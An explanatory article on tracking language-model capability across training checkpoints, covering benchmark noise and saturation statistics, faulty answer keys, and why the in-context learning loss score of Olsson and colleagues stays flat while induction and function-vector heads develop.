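# Tracking capability progress during training when benchmarks saturate and window-based losses stay flat

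## What a flat score during training can and cannot show

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Training adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps, each of which makes the text in the training data slightly more probable. A full run can last for months, so developers track progress by saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals and measuring each one in the same way. A training curve plots those measurements against the number of steps.

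Most training curves plot either a loss or a test score. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, measured in nats. Lower is better: the loss is 0.69 nats at a probability of one half and 0.11 nats at nine tenths. Developers usually average the loss over a large body of text that they kept out of training, and they can also average it separately by position. Loss tends to fall as a document goes on because the model has more context, which is the text it has read so far. A fixed-window metric is a number computed from losses at set positions or over a set length of context.

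A test, or benchmark, is a fixed set of items, each a question or task with a rule for marking the answer. Accuracy is the share of items the model gets right. Its floor is zero or the rate of lucky guesses (25% with four options), and its ceiling is the score a perfect model would get, which can be below 100% if some items are faulty.

When one of these curves goes flat, there are five possible explanations:

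1. Learning has stopped. The later checkpoint is no better than the earlier one at the thing the test is about.
2. The test is at its ceiling. The model already solves nearly every item that has a correct answer key, and further improvement has nowhere to register.
3. The test is at its floor. A model that used to be hopeless at every item and is now close to solving many of them still scores zero, or 25%.
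4. Noise is larger than the change. The score did move, but by less than it moves for no reason at all.
5. Gains and losses cancel within the metric. The model got better at some of what goes into the number and worse at the rest, or the formula subtracts the improvement away.

All but the first of these explanations concern the measurement rather than the model, and a developer has to rule them out before concluding that continuing the run won't improve the model. More than one can apply at once. For example, a test may have one group of items at the ceiling and another at the floor, so that the total falls in between and neither problem is visible. Definitions of saturation vary. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated only if its top models are both statistically alike and near the ceiling, and "stagnated" if they are alike but not near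 it.

### Two checkpoints and a thousand items

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which 50 are hard. Between two checkpoints only the hard group changes.

| Group | Items | Solved by earlier checkpoint | Solved by later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 918 | 918 |
| Hard | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 918 (91.8%) | 928 (92.8%) |

Is a rise of one point worth anything? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers might equally well have used. The standard error is then the typical distance between the score on this draw and the score on the whole pool. For items marked simply right or wrong, with a score s on n items, it is

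SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

which comes to 0.87 points for the earlier checkpoint and 0.82 for the later. For the difference between two scores, treated as if they came from separate tests, the standard error is

SE of difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

or about 1.2 points. By the usual convention a difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, here 2.3 points, before anyone takes it seriously. One point is nowhere near that. On a chart with error bars the curve would look flat.

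The calculation above ignores that both checkpoints answered the same 1,000 items. A paired comparison accounts for this by calculating the standard error from the difference on each item. Here the differences are +1 on ten items and 0 on the other 990. Their variance is 0.0099, so the standard error of the mean difference is √(0.0099/1,000), or 0.31 points, and the same one-point rise is now 3.2 standard errors. Miller explains that the comparison is more precise because mostly the same questions are easy for both models. Subtracting item by item removes this shared variation.

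The sign test reaches the same conclusion more simply. It ignores every item on which the checkpoints agree and checks whether the remaining results could be coin tosses. Ten gains and no losses is like ten heads in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Doubling that to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p of about 0.002. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that the sign test, the paired standard error and the bootstrap (which redraws the items many times) give practically the same result. All three reduce to the number of gains minus the number of losses, divided by the square root of their sum.

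Real data are noisier than this example. Suppose that 60 of the ordinary items had also changed, 30 from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong. The totals would still be 91.8% and 92.8%, but there would now be 40 gains and 30 losses. The sign test would give p of about 0.28, so a paired comparison of the whole test would no longer detect the improvement. The hard group on its own would still show ten gains and no losses.

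This is a good argument for reporting hard items separately, provided the analyst chooses them before looking at the results. If "hard" means "whatever the earlier checkpoint got wrong", the group's score starts at zero and can only go up. Some of those failures were bad luck, and the model will get those items right on the next attempt without having learned anything. The label has to come from another source, such as the item writers' ratings or the results of other models.

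### Where the noise comes from

*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) tracked seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and computer code. In eight of nine task categories, the 13-billion-parameter model's scores rose over the long run but fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next, and the fluctuations persisted. Many individual items kept alternating between right and wrong late into training. Over the last fifth of that model's checkpoints, its multiple-choice score had a mean of 50.7% and a standard deviation of 2.9 points, while its mathematical reasoning score had a mean of 26.1% and a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. Scores were not reliably steadier in larger models.

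So on those multiple-choice questions, neither a two-point rise between neighbouring checkpoints nor a stall of the same size is evidence of whether the model is learning. Dividing the spread of scores between models by this jitter gives a signal-to-noise ratio, which developers can use to choose tests. Averaging the parameters of several neighbouring checkpoints into one model made the scores steadier in most categories, and often slightly higher.

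The jitter in a training curve is only part of the uncertainty. Wang separates prediction noise from data noise, whose variances add up to the total variance. Prediction noise arises because a model may answer the same question differently on another try or a few training steps later. Data noise arises from which questions happened to be included in the test. Since every checkpoint is tested on the same questions, a training curve shows only the prediction noise, and even a perfectly smooth curve may be a poor measure of the model's skill. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always answered a given question the same way, its score would vary by about five from one set of 100 questions to the next.

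Whether data noise matters depends on the claim. In the invented example above, if the answers are repeatable, the later checkpoint solves ten more of these items, and no statistics are needed to show it. The p-value is relevant to whether the later checkpoint would also do better on other items of the same sort, which is nearly always what developers care about.

Wang also gives a real example in which the conclusion depends on the analysis. Two training runs, A and B, started from the same checkpoint, and the developers scored both along the way on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. B scored higher at every step. In an unpaired analysis this lead was not meaningful, because A came out ahead in many of the redrawn sets of tasks. Pairing the tasks put B ahead by 1.7 standard errors, which is only suggestive. When Wang also averaged each task's score over five consecutive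 checkpoints, the lead grew to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging helped because prediction noise in those runs was about six times the data noise, and averaging reduces only prediction noise. However, an average over five checkpoints cannot show when, within those five, something changed.

Another way to reduce prediction noise is to have the model answer each item several times. In Miller's example, where item difficulties are spread evenly from impossible to certain, two answers per item cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest is data noise. When the answer is a single token, developers can record the probability the model gives to the right option instead of sampling answers. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. A lower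 temperature makes answers repeat, but it also rounds each item's score to 0 or 1, and in his true-or-false example this triples the variance between items.

All these formulas assume that the items are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions at once. Miller's corrected standard error for DROP is three times the naive one. Developers therefore need to keep the result on every item for every checkpoint. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, also argues that an evaluation should be treated as a table of items because two totals are not enough.

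### Three runs in ten, then six in ten

Some tests are run so few times that even a large change in the score proves little. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). A newer checkpoint of the same model completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

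The success rate doubled from three in ten attempts to six in ten, but these counts alone do not establish that the newer checkpoint is better at the exercise. By Fisher's exact test, if nine of the twenty attempts succeed, chance alone would divide the successes between two groups of ten at least this unevenly with a probability of about 0.37.

These results also do not rule out an improvement. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, each checkpoint would need roughly forty attempts to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pairing results by item would not help, because the test has only one item. More attempts would show only how the two checkpoints compare on this one network.

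AISI also had evidence from a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which the newer checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts and no earlier model had finished. Counting completed steps would be more sensitive than counting finished runs, since it gives partial credit. For example, the earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones".

### Faulty answer keys

AISI also has a set of shorter, self-contained hacking tasks, six of which it estimates would take an expert more than eight hours each. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so its score on them is at the ceiling, and a later checkpoint can at best tie with it.

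Wrong answer keys are fairly common, and they put a benchmark's ceiling below 100%, where it is harder to recognise. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found errors in about 5% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems on which leading models then scored about 95%.

If a test has wrong answer keys for 3% of its items, a model that answers everything correctly scores 97%. When such a model's score rises from 95% to 96.5% between two checkpoints, its real errors fall from 2% of items to 0.5%, a reduction of three quarters. The measured errors fall from 5% to 3.5%, a reduction of less than a third, because both figures include the 3% of items with wrong keys.

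A developer could easily miss this improvement. With 1,000 items, the unpaired standard error of the difference is 0.9 points, so a rise of 1.5 points falls short of the conventional threshold for significance, even though the model has eliminated most of its remaining mistakes.

The sum depends on the assumption that the model never agrees with a wrong key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, give reason to doubt this. They searched the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items for items on which stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to contradict the key, which is a good sign that the key is wrong. One reward model (a model trained to grade other models' answers) matched these suspect keys 78% of the time, against 38% for comparable models. Land and Bikel think it may have been trained on the test items or tuned too closely to that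 kind of test, but they cannot tell which from the answers alone.

If the model in the example agrees with 38% of the wrong keys throughout, the highest score it can reach is about 98.1%, and the rise from 95% to 96.5% removes just under half of its real errors instead of three quarters. If its agreement with wrong keys rose from 38% to 78% between the checkpoints, that alone would add 1.2 points, most of the rise, with no improvement in ability. These rates come from tests in which models mostly choose the better of two answers, so they are not a guide to arithmetic problems. Still, a small rise near the ceiling can mean a large improvement or almost none, and finding out which requires inspecting the disputed items.

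### Gains and losses that cancel

There is a clear case of cancellation, though it may seem the least likely of the five explanations. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, studied how small language models learn subject-verb agreement. They used PolyPythia, a family of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Its makers trained each size ten times from different random starting points and saved many checkpoints from the first few hundred steps. The test compares the probabilities of two verb forms. For example, after "The athlete near the bikes", a model should assign a higher probability to "is" than to "are".

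Average accuracy hardly improved until somewhere between step 256 and step 512, and in some cases it fell. The results look quite different when split by type of sentence. At the start, the models preferred "is", the more frequent word, almost regardless of the sentence. They therefore got singular subjects right and plural subjects wrong, which averages about 50%, the same as guessing. Between roughly step 128 and step 512, accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects that stood alone or had another plural noun after them, and dropped sharply on singular subjects followed by a plural noun, as in the sentence about the athlete, because the models had started to go by the nearest noun. This rule is better than always choosing "is", but it gives the wrong answer when a plural noun follows a singular subject, which the earlier rule got right. Accuracy improved on all types of sentence only later.

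Michaelov and Arnett describe the work as exploratory, and it covers one construction in one language. But the groups were defined in advance, because the sentence types come from older experiments on human speakers, who make the same kind of mistake.

An average loss can also hide changes, though usually for a different reason. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) traces the loss on single tokens in their contexts through training. In the examples it plots, the loss on a token stays high for a while, drops within a fairly short stretch of training and then stays low. Different tokens drop at very different times, so their combined loss follows a smooth curve. The plotted examples were picked for their strong signal, so they don't show what share of all tokens behaves this way, but the full record of a million tokens is public. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model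 Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) sort training examples into clusters whose losses change together, and also find sudden improvements within clusters that the total loss does not reveal.

In these cases, the average barely moves because the drops are small in proportion to the whole, even if nothing cancels them. If the loss on one token in ten thousand falls by 3 nats, the average falls by 0.0003 nats, which is too little to notice on a chart. As with the hard items in the invented test, the remedy is to measure the affected tokens separately.

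Evaluating on more documents does not help when the metric's formula cancels out the improvement. Suppose a developer tracks how much a model benefits from a longer context by taking the loss near the 50th token of a document minus the loss near the 500th. If training lowers both losses by 0.3 nats, the difference does not change.

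## A difference in loss that stays constant: the in-context learning score

The metric in that last example went flat in this way when Olsson, Elhage and colleagues computed it for 34 transformers, at many checkpoints each, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). It jumped to about 0.4 nats early in training and hardly changed after that, even in models trained for much longer. The value was much the same for a tiny two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters.

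In-context learning is a model's use of information in its context, without any change to its parameters. Researchers measure it in two ways. One is few-shot accuracy, the share of new cases a model gets right after a few worked examples in the prompt. The other, which goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), is how far the loss falls as the context grows, on any text. Olsson and colleagues preferred the second because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, though they accept that it cannot isolate any particular skill.

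If a higher number is to mean more benefit from context, their score is

S = L(50) − L(500)

where L(n) is the average loss on the nth token of 10,000 text excerpts, the same ones for every model and checkpoint. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily. By the 50th token a text has usually given away its language and type, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token excerpts. Their formal definition of this "in-context learning score" has the opposite sign, L(500) − L(50), although they switch to the positive version when reporting the main result. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) keeps the negative sign, so on its charts a falling line means that context helps more.

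### An early jump and a plateau

Olsson and colleagues trained most of the models for their study. The main small models have one to six layers, and half of them have only attention layers. Each was trained on about 10 billion tokens and has 200 checkpoints. The six full-scale models range from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion, but each has only 14 or 15 checkpoints, mostly at step numbers that double from one checkpoint to the next. The remaining models are variants with a modified architecture or different training text.

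In models with more than one layer, S was below 0.15 nats before the jump and roughly 0.4 nats after it. More than three quarters of its final value appeared during the jump. The paper's main text places the jump at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while the technical description of the small models gives about 1 to 3 billion. For the large models, this is perhaps the first 1 or 2% of training.

Induction heads form inside the network at the same time. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each layer has several. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If B came after A earlier in the text and A now appears again, the head makes B more probable. This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it. When A appears again, the second finds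 the earlier position whose record is A, which is where B stands, and raises the probability of B. A standard one-layer model can't combine two heads like this, and the standard one-layer models never showed the jump.

Olsson and colleagues identified these heads by giving the models a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Memorised phrases can't help predict the repeat, so a head that predicts it must be using the context.

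The opening of the first Harry Potter book shows the effect on ordinary text. After the jump, a model is much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that has already occurred several times. It is worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" came after both earlier instances of "Mrs". The jump is therefore a net change, since some tokens become harder to predict.

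Two experiments support the idea that induction heads cause the jump. In one, a small change to the architecture let a single layer match on the preceding token. With this change, the jump also appeared in one-layer models and came earlier than usual in two-layer models. In the other, Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time from trained small models. In the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of S from the start of the jump until the end of training.

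The evidence on full-scale models is weaker. Nobody removed heads from them in this study, so the evidence is mainly about timing, which was measured coarsely. For most of these models, two neighbouring checkpoints fall at about 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens. Two changes between those checkpoints would look simultaneous whether or not one caused the other.

### Why equal scores can hide very different models

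The plateau is odd because the models themselves kept improving. Larger models had lower losses at every position, and the loss at token 50 went on falling during training. Because equal gains at both positions cancel, very different models can have the same score, as in this invented example:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at token 50 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Loss at token 500 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
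| S | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Typical probability of the right token at 50 | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| Typical probability of the right token at 500 | 2.7% | 11.1% |

The stronger model's loss on the 50th token is one nat lower than the weaker model's loss on the 500th, with a tenth of the context. Both models have the same S, so a developer who saw only S could not tell which was stronger.

The last two rows are e raised to minus the loss, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities. Because losses are logarithms, a difference between two losses corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. An S of 0.4 means that, for both models, the typical probability is about 1.5 times as high at token 500 as at token 50. On other scales, the stronger model gains more from context. Its typical probability rises by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the weaker model, and its loss falls by 15%, compared with 10%.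 The two models therefore show the same amount of in-context learning only when it is measured in nats.

The claim is also only approximately true. If losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, S has an unpaired standard error of about 0.04 nats with 10,000 excerpts. Pairing the excerpts makes comparisons between models more precise, but with one training run per model, differences of a few hundredths of a nat are weak evidence. We still need to explain why S varies so little when the losses themselves vary so much.

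### Other positions in the text

Olsson and colleagues tested whether this result depended on the choice of tokens 50 and 500. On the full-scale models, they fixed the later position at token 8,192, the last in the context, and varied the earlier one. The score still differed only slightly between models, and for some choices the small models did slightly better.

They then found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, possibly because a large model has learned more about the world and needs less context to identify the text. After that, the loss of a large model and that of a small one fall by about the same amount. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) similarly found that longer contexts seemed to matter less to larger models, perhaps because their capacity lets them make better use of short ones.

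This also explains why changing the positions made no difference. If two models' loss curves run parallel after the first ten tokens, any two positions beyond that point will give both models the same score. Trying other positions shows that the result doesn't depend on choosing 50 and 500, but it can't reveal an improvement that lowers the loss equally at every position after the first ten tokens, because the subtraction cancels it.

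Kaplan and colleagues had already measured the loss position by position, in models with contexts of 1,024 tokens. Larger models did better at every position except the first, where there is nothing to go on. For a model of a given size, the loss fell as a power law in position. A power law that levels off has the form

L(n) = a + c·n^(−b)

where a is the level the loss approaches, c is the amount by which it starts above that level, and b sets how quickly it comes down. The table below gives losses from two invented curves of this form. The smaller model has a = 3.4, c = 4 and b = 0.5, and the larger has a = 2.0, c = 5.4 and b = 0.6.

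| Position | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.40 | 7.40 |
| 10 | 4.66 | 3.36 |
| 50 | 3.97 | 2.52 |
| 500 | 3.58 | 2.13 |
| S | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The two models have the same loss at the first token. The larger model's loss is 1.3 nats lower by token 10 and 1.45 nats lower at both token 50 and token 500. Because S compares the losses at tokens 50 and 500, it is the same for both models. A score that started at the first token would distinguish them, at 3.82 nats for the smaller model and 5.27 for the larger.

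The invented curves also show that a power law alone does not make S constant. The scores match only if the larger model's b is 0.6. If b stayed at 0.5, its S would be 0.52. The curves of real models would have to line up in a similar way, by coincidence or for some reason, at every size from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

### Maps of loss by position and training step

A fuller record is a map with training steps along one axis, positions in the text along the other, and colour for the loss. A fixed position gives the learning curve for that position, and a fixed step gives one checkpoint's loss across the whole context. S is the difference between two of the learning curves, so it doesn't show the loss at other positions or the level of the two curves.

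Olsson and colleagues plotted such maps for their models, along with maps of how fast the loss changes with the logarithm of the position. Before the jump, the loss largely stopped improving at around token 50, whereas after the jump it kept falling well beyond that point. The maps are better evidence than S alone that the jump is real, because they do not depend on any particular pair of positions.

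The slope map is closely related to S, which is the total downward slope between two positions:

S = −∫ (dL / d ln n) d ln n, taken from n = 50 to n = 500

A benefit of 0.4 nats over a tenfold increase in position averages 0.12 nats per doubling of the context, but it may be spread unevenly. If a later checkpoint gained 0.05 nats more than before between tokens 50 and 150, and 0.05 less between tokens 150 and 500, S would not change. The slope map would show both changes, as well as any changes before token 50 or after token 500. An improvement that is equal at all positions leaves both S and the slope unchanged, so it appears only in the map of the loss itself.

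These records also show the order in which models learn. Kaplan and colleagues found that models learn short-range patterns before longer-range ones. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) measured the loss of the open model Pythia 12B on artificial sequences that follow only simple word statistics. Early in training the loss was the same at all positions, but in later checkpoints it fell slowly over the course of each sequence.

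Long-range learning late in training may be consistent with a score that stops moving after a few billion tokens. The standard runs of Kaplan and colleagues lasted 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, so an interval of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would fall at roughly steps 4,800 to 9,500. Much of the "later" learning could be the same jump, or could involve distances that S does not cover. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different data and models.

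### Does a flat score mean that context use has stopped improving?

Olsson and colleagues argue that in-context learning can still be improving while the score stays constant, because loss gets harder to reduce as training goes on. Early in training, a model can lower its loss a great deal just by memorising which words tend to follow which. Later, more sophisticated methods bring smaller reductions. A model that still gains 0.4 nats from the context when its loss at token 50 is already low may therefore be doing something more difficult than it did before.

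Suppose, for example, that a text mentions early on that Canberra is the capital of Australia and returns to the subject 400 tokens later. A weak model can predict the second "Canberra" only by copying the first, so its use of context shows up in S. A stronger model has already learned the capital and predicts both mentions well, so it benefits less from context on this word, and S falls. If S over the whole text stays the same, the stronger model must benefit more from context elsewhere.

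However, the argument assumes that general knowledge and context supply much of the same information. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that they don't. In that case, a model could keep learning facts and grammar, which lower the loss at both positions equally, while its use of context stayed the same after the jump. S would still be flat, but the model would not have learned any harder skill in using context.

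One of their side results suggests some overlap, at least in small models. When they removed attention heads other than induction heads, S usually went up, so the damaged models seemed better at in-context learning. Their explanation is that the model could predict some tokens either from context or by ordinary means, so context helped more when the ordinary means were impaired. If that is right, improving a model's ordinary predictions should push S down, and something has to push it back up for S to stay flat.

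In the small attention-only models, though, induction heads still accounted for almost all of S at the end of training, so any compensating improvement there probably came from the same heads improving rather than from a new mechanism. There is no comparable evidence for the full-scale models. Olsson and colleagues are more confident that induction heads explain most in-context learning at the time of the jump than at the end of training, since a lot could change while the score stays constant.

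So when S levels off, a developer can't conclude either that the model has finished learning to use context or that it is learning harder ways to do so. A rise in S is also ambiguous, because it can come from worse predictions at token 50.

### Looking for an explanation

Olsson and colleagues discuss the constant score under the heading "Unexplained Curiosities". They write that the advantage large models gain in the first ten tokens makes the result "strange" rather than "shocking". They don't claim to know why the growing ability to use context and the growing difficulty of what remains balance so exactly.

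Later work offers part of an answer. Any text has some unpredictability that no model can remove. Let H(n) be the lowest loss that any model could reach on average with n tokens of context, and let e(n) be the amount by which a given model falls short of it. Then L(n) = H(n) + e(n), and

S = [H(50) − H(500)] + [e(50) − e(500)]

The first bracket depends only on the text. If a model's shortfall is the same at both positions, the second bracket is zero, so S has the same value for every such model, however large that shortfall is.

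Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, give a reason to expect such a plateau. Statistical links between words weaken with distance, so it takes more training data to distinguish long-range links from chance. On their account, a model can use context only up to a certain distance, which grows as a power law with the amount of training data. The loss at each position then falls towards its own H(n), and gets there sooner at early positions. They tested the theory on models trained from scratch on short stories and Wikipedia articles, and the predicted loss curves matched the measured ones well.

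The theory implies three stages for S. While the usable distance is below 50 tokens, the extra context at token 500 doesn't help, and S is near zero. As the distance grows from 50 to 500, S rises. Beyond 500, S settles at H(50) − H(500), the same for all models. This only partly matches what Olsson and colleagues saw. The loss at token 50 kept falling after the jump and was lower in larger models, so it had not reached its minimum. The models' losses were therefore still above the minimum at both positions, and the theory does not explain why the excess should be the same at both. A gradually growing distance also doesn't obviously produce a jump within a single doubling of the data.

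S can also differ between models trained on the same text. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found that loss fell more from early to late in the context in models that copy or reuse their layers than in a standard model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One of these models gained more from context than the standard model but still had a higher loss at the end of it. To smooth out spikes at single positions, they average the loss over tokens 40 to 60 and over tokens 490 to 510. They plot the two averages separately because a change in the difference can come from either.

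## How well losses over a context window track the skills they stand for

Most researchers now use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning rather than a fall in loss like the one S measures. The choice matters because few-shot accuracy and S, which later work calls the token-loss difference, may not rise and fall together. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that the two depend largely on different parts of the network.

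The study covers 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. It uses 45 short language tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, naming a country's capital or translating a word into French. Each prompt contains ten solved examples followed by a new case.

### Two kinds of attention head

Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, are one candidate for the source of few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt looked for these heads much as Olsson and colleagues had, using sequences of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. A head's induction score is the share of attention it gives, from each repeated token, to the token that followed that token's first occurrence. They averaged this score over 1,000 sequences.

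The other candidate is the function-vector head, an attention head whose output carries a compact representation of the task. If the examples in a prompt are "hot, cold" and "big, small", its output amounts to an instruction to give the opposite. The test for such a head has three steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts for a task and record the head's average output.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" may now go with "small" and the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
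3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt with the recorded average in place of the head's own output. The function-vector score is how much this raises the probability of the correct answer.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. The scores are still related, since in most models the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked similarly on the function-vector score.

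This correlation complicates experiments that disable one kind of head to see what the model can no longer do. Yin and Steinhardt disabled between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average across the tasks, so the output no longer depended on the prompt. When they chose induction heads by score alone, few-shot accuracy fell further than when they disabled random heads. But some of those induction heads also acted as function-vector heads, so they repeated the experiment for each kind of head while sparing the top 2% of the other kind.

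| Heads disabled | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing function-vector heads | Similar to disabling random heads, in models above 1 billion parameters | The larger effect, in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing induction heads | Large drop | The smaller effect |

Both results depend on model size. In the smallest model (70 million parameters), the two kinds of head were about equally important for few-shot accuracy, and the gap widened as models grew. For the token-loss difference, neither kind mattered more than random heads in the smallest models, and the lead of induction heads shrank in the larger ones. The experiments also used finished models, so they show which heads a trained model relies on, and these may not be the heads that drove its improvement at each stage of training.

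The token-loss difference responds little to disabling function-vector heads, probably because this raises the loss by a similar amount across most of the document. Kapl and colleagues repeated the experiment on three models of about 3 billion parameters, got the same two results, and also recorded the increase in loss at each position in the text. When they disabled 9% of the heads, all of them function-vector heads, the loss rose from early in the document and the increase then stayed roughly level. When they disabled induction heads instead, the increase grew with position.

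An increase in loss that is the same at token 50 and token 500 does not change the token-loss difference. Function-vector heads can therefore look unimportant on this measure while contributing a great deal to the model's predictions. In the standard model of the three, disabling function-vector heads did more harm than disabling induction heads, even late in the context, but induction heads appeared more important when measured by the token-loss difference.

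### Following both measures through training

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared near step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off or falling slightly. Function-vector heads appeared near step 16,000 and strengthened until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared and kept improving gradually for the rest of training. These timings are approximate because the study used only eight checkpoints per model.

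Many heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They conjecture that induction heads may be a simpler mechanism from which the more effective function-vector heads develop. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score.

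Two separate studies, which used different models, together suggest that the token-loss difference jumps when induction heads form and then stays flat while few-shot skill keeps growing. The evidence for the plateau comes from Olsson and colleagues. Yin and Steinhardt plotted head scores and few-shot accuracy over training checkpoints, but not the token-loss difference, so the combined pattern is an inference.

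The timing is at least consistent with this. A Pythia step covers about 2 million tokens, so induction heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens, close to where Olsson and colleagues saw the jump. Function-vector heads appeared after more than 30 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on only 10 billion tokens, so if those models developed at a similar pace, training ended before function-vector heads would have formed.

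Kapl and colleagues tracked few-shot skill and the token-loss difference in the same three models. During training, few-shot scores improved in all three while the token-loss difference declined, which is a bigger problem for using that difference to track skill than a plateau would be. They scored checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter models every 2,000 steps, or about 4.7 billion tokens. They measured few-shot skill on 19 tasks with ten examples each, giving partial credit for answers that shared words with the correct one, and measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 long web documents.

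The gap between the losses at early and late positions shrank because predictions improved more at the early positions. For example, if the loss falls by 0.30 nats near token 50 and by 0.25 nats near token 500, the model has improved at both positions, but the gap has shrunk by 0.05 nats. A developer who watched only the gap would think the model was getting worse at using its context.

Each of these models comes from a single training run. The first regular checkpoint comes too late to show the early jump, and the final 15% of the run used a data mixture with more mathematics and code. The size and shape of the decline may therefore not carry over fully to other models, but the two measures did move in opposite directions in these models.

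A decline can also be genuine. In another experiment, Kapl and colleagues trained small transformers to label handwritten characters. Each sequence showed eight labelled images and then a ninth for the model to label. Because every character kept the same label throughout training, a model could look for the answer among the eight images or remember it from earlier training.

To measure the use of context alone, they tested the models on unfamiliar characters whose labels were reassigned for each sequence. Accuracy on this test rose early and then gradually fell, while accuracy from memory improved. This direct test showed that the models had come to rely less on context. The token-loss difference can't show this, because it changes in the same way when a model's early predictions become as good as its later ones.

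### A higher score for a model that predicts worse

The three models share the same training data but differ in how they get their layers. The standard model, called dense in the paper, has 36 separate layers from the start. The depth-grown model begins with four layers and repeatedly copies its middle four until it has 36, after which the copies continue to train independently. The looped model runs one block of eight layers twice. Text passes through 36 layers, but only 28 have their own parameters, so the model is smaller, at about 2.45 billion parameters.

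| Result at the end of training, relative to the standard model | Depth-grown | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss from around token 50 to around token 500 | Larger | Larger |
| Loss at the end of a 4,096-token document | Lower | Higher |
| GSM8K accuracy with eight examples | About 7 points higher | Slightly higher |
| Few-shot score on the 19 short tasks | Higher | About the same |
| Average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests | 1.6 points higher | 0.8 points lower |

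The depth-grown and looped models both have higher loss than the standard model at the early tokens of each document, especially the first eight. The gap then narrows. The depth-grown model matches the standard model at around token 1,000 and has lower loss from there on, while the looped model's loss remains higher throughout the 4,096 tokens.

The two models with the higher scores were still behind around token 500, and they predicted worse at both ends of the stretch of text that the token-loss difference covers. They scored higher because their disadvantage was larger at the beginning than at the end. A longer stretch would have shown a real advantage for the depth-grown model, but the looped model had no advantage anywhere in the document.

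Despite its higher loss, the looped model beat the standard model on GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems. Kapl and colleagues gave the models zero, one, two, four or eight solved problems before each new one, and both the looped and depth-grown models beat the standard one every time. Some of that lead doesn't come from learning from examples, because it was there without any. The change in the lead as examples are added is more informative about that learning. The depth-grown model's lead grew to about 7 points, whereas the looped model's had almost disappeared by eight examples.

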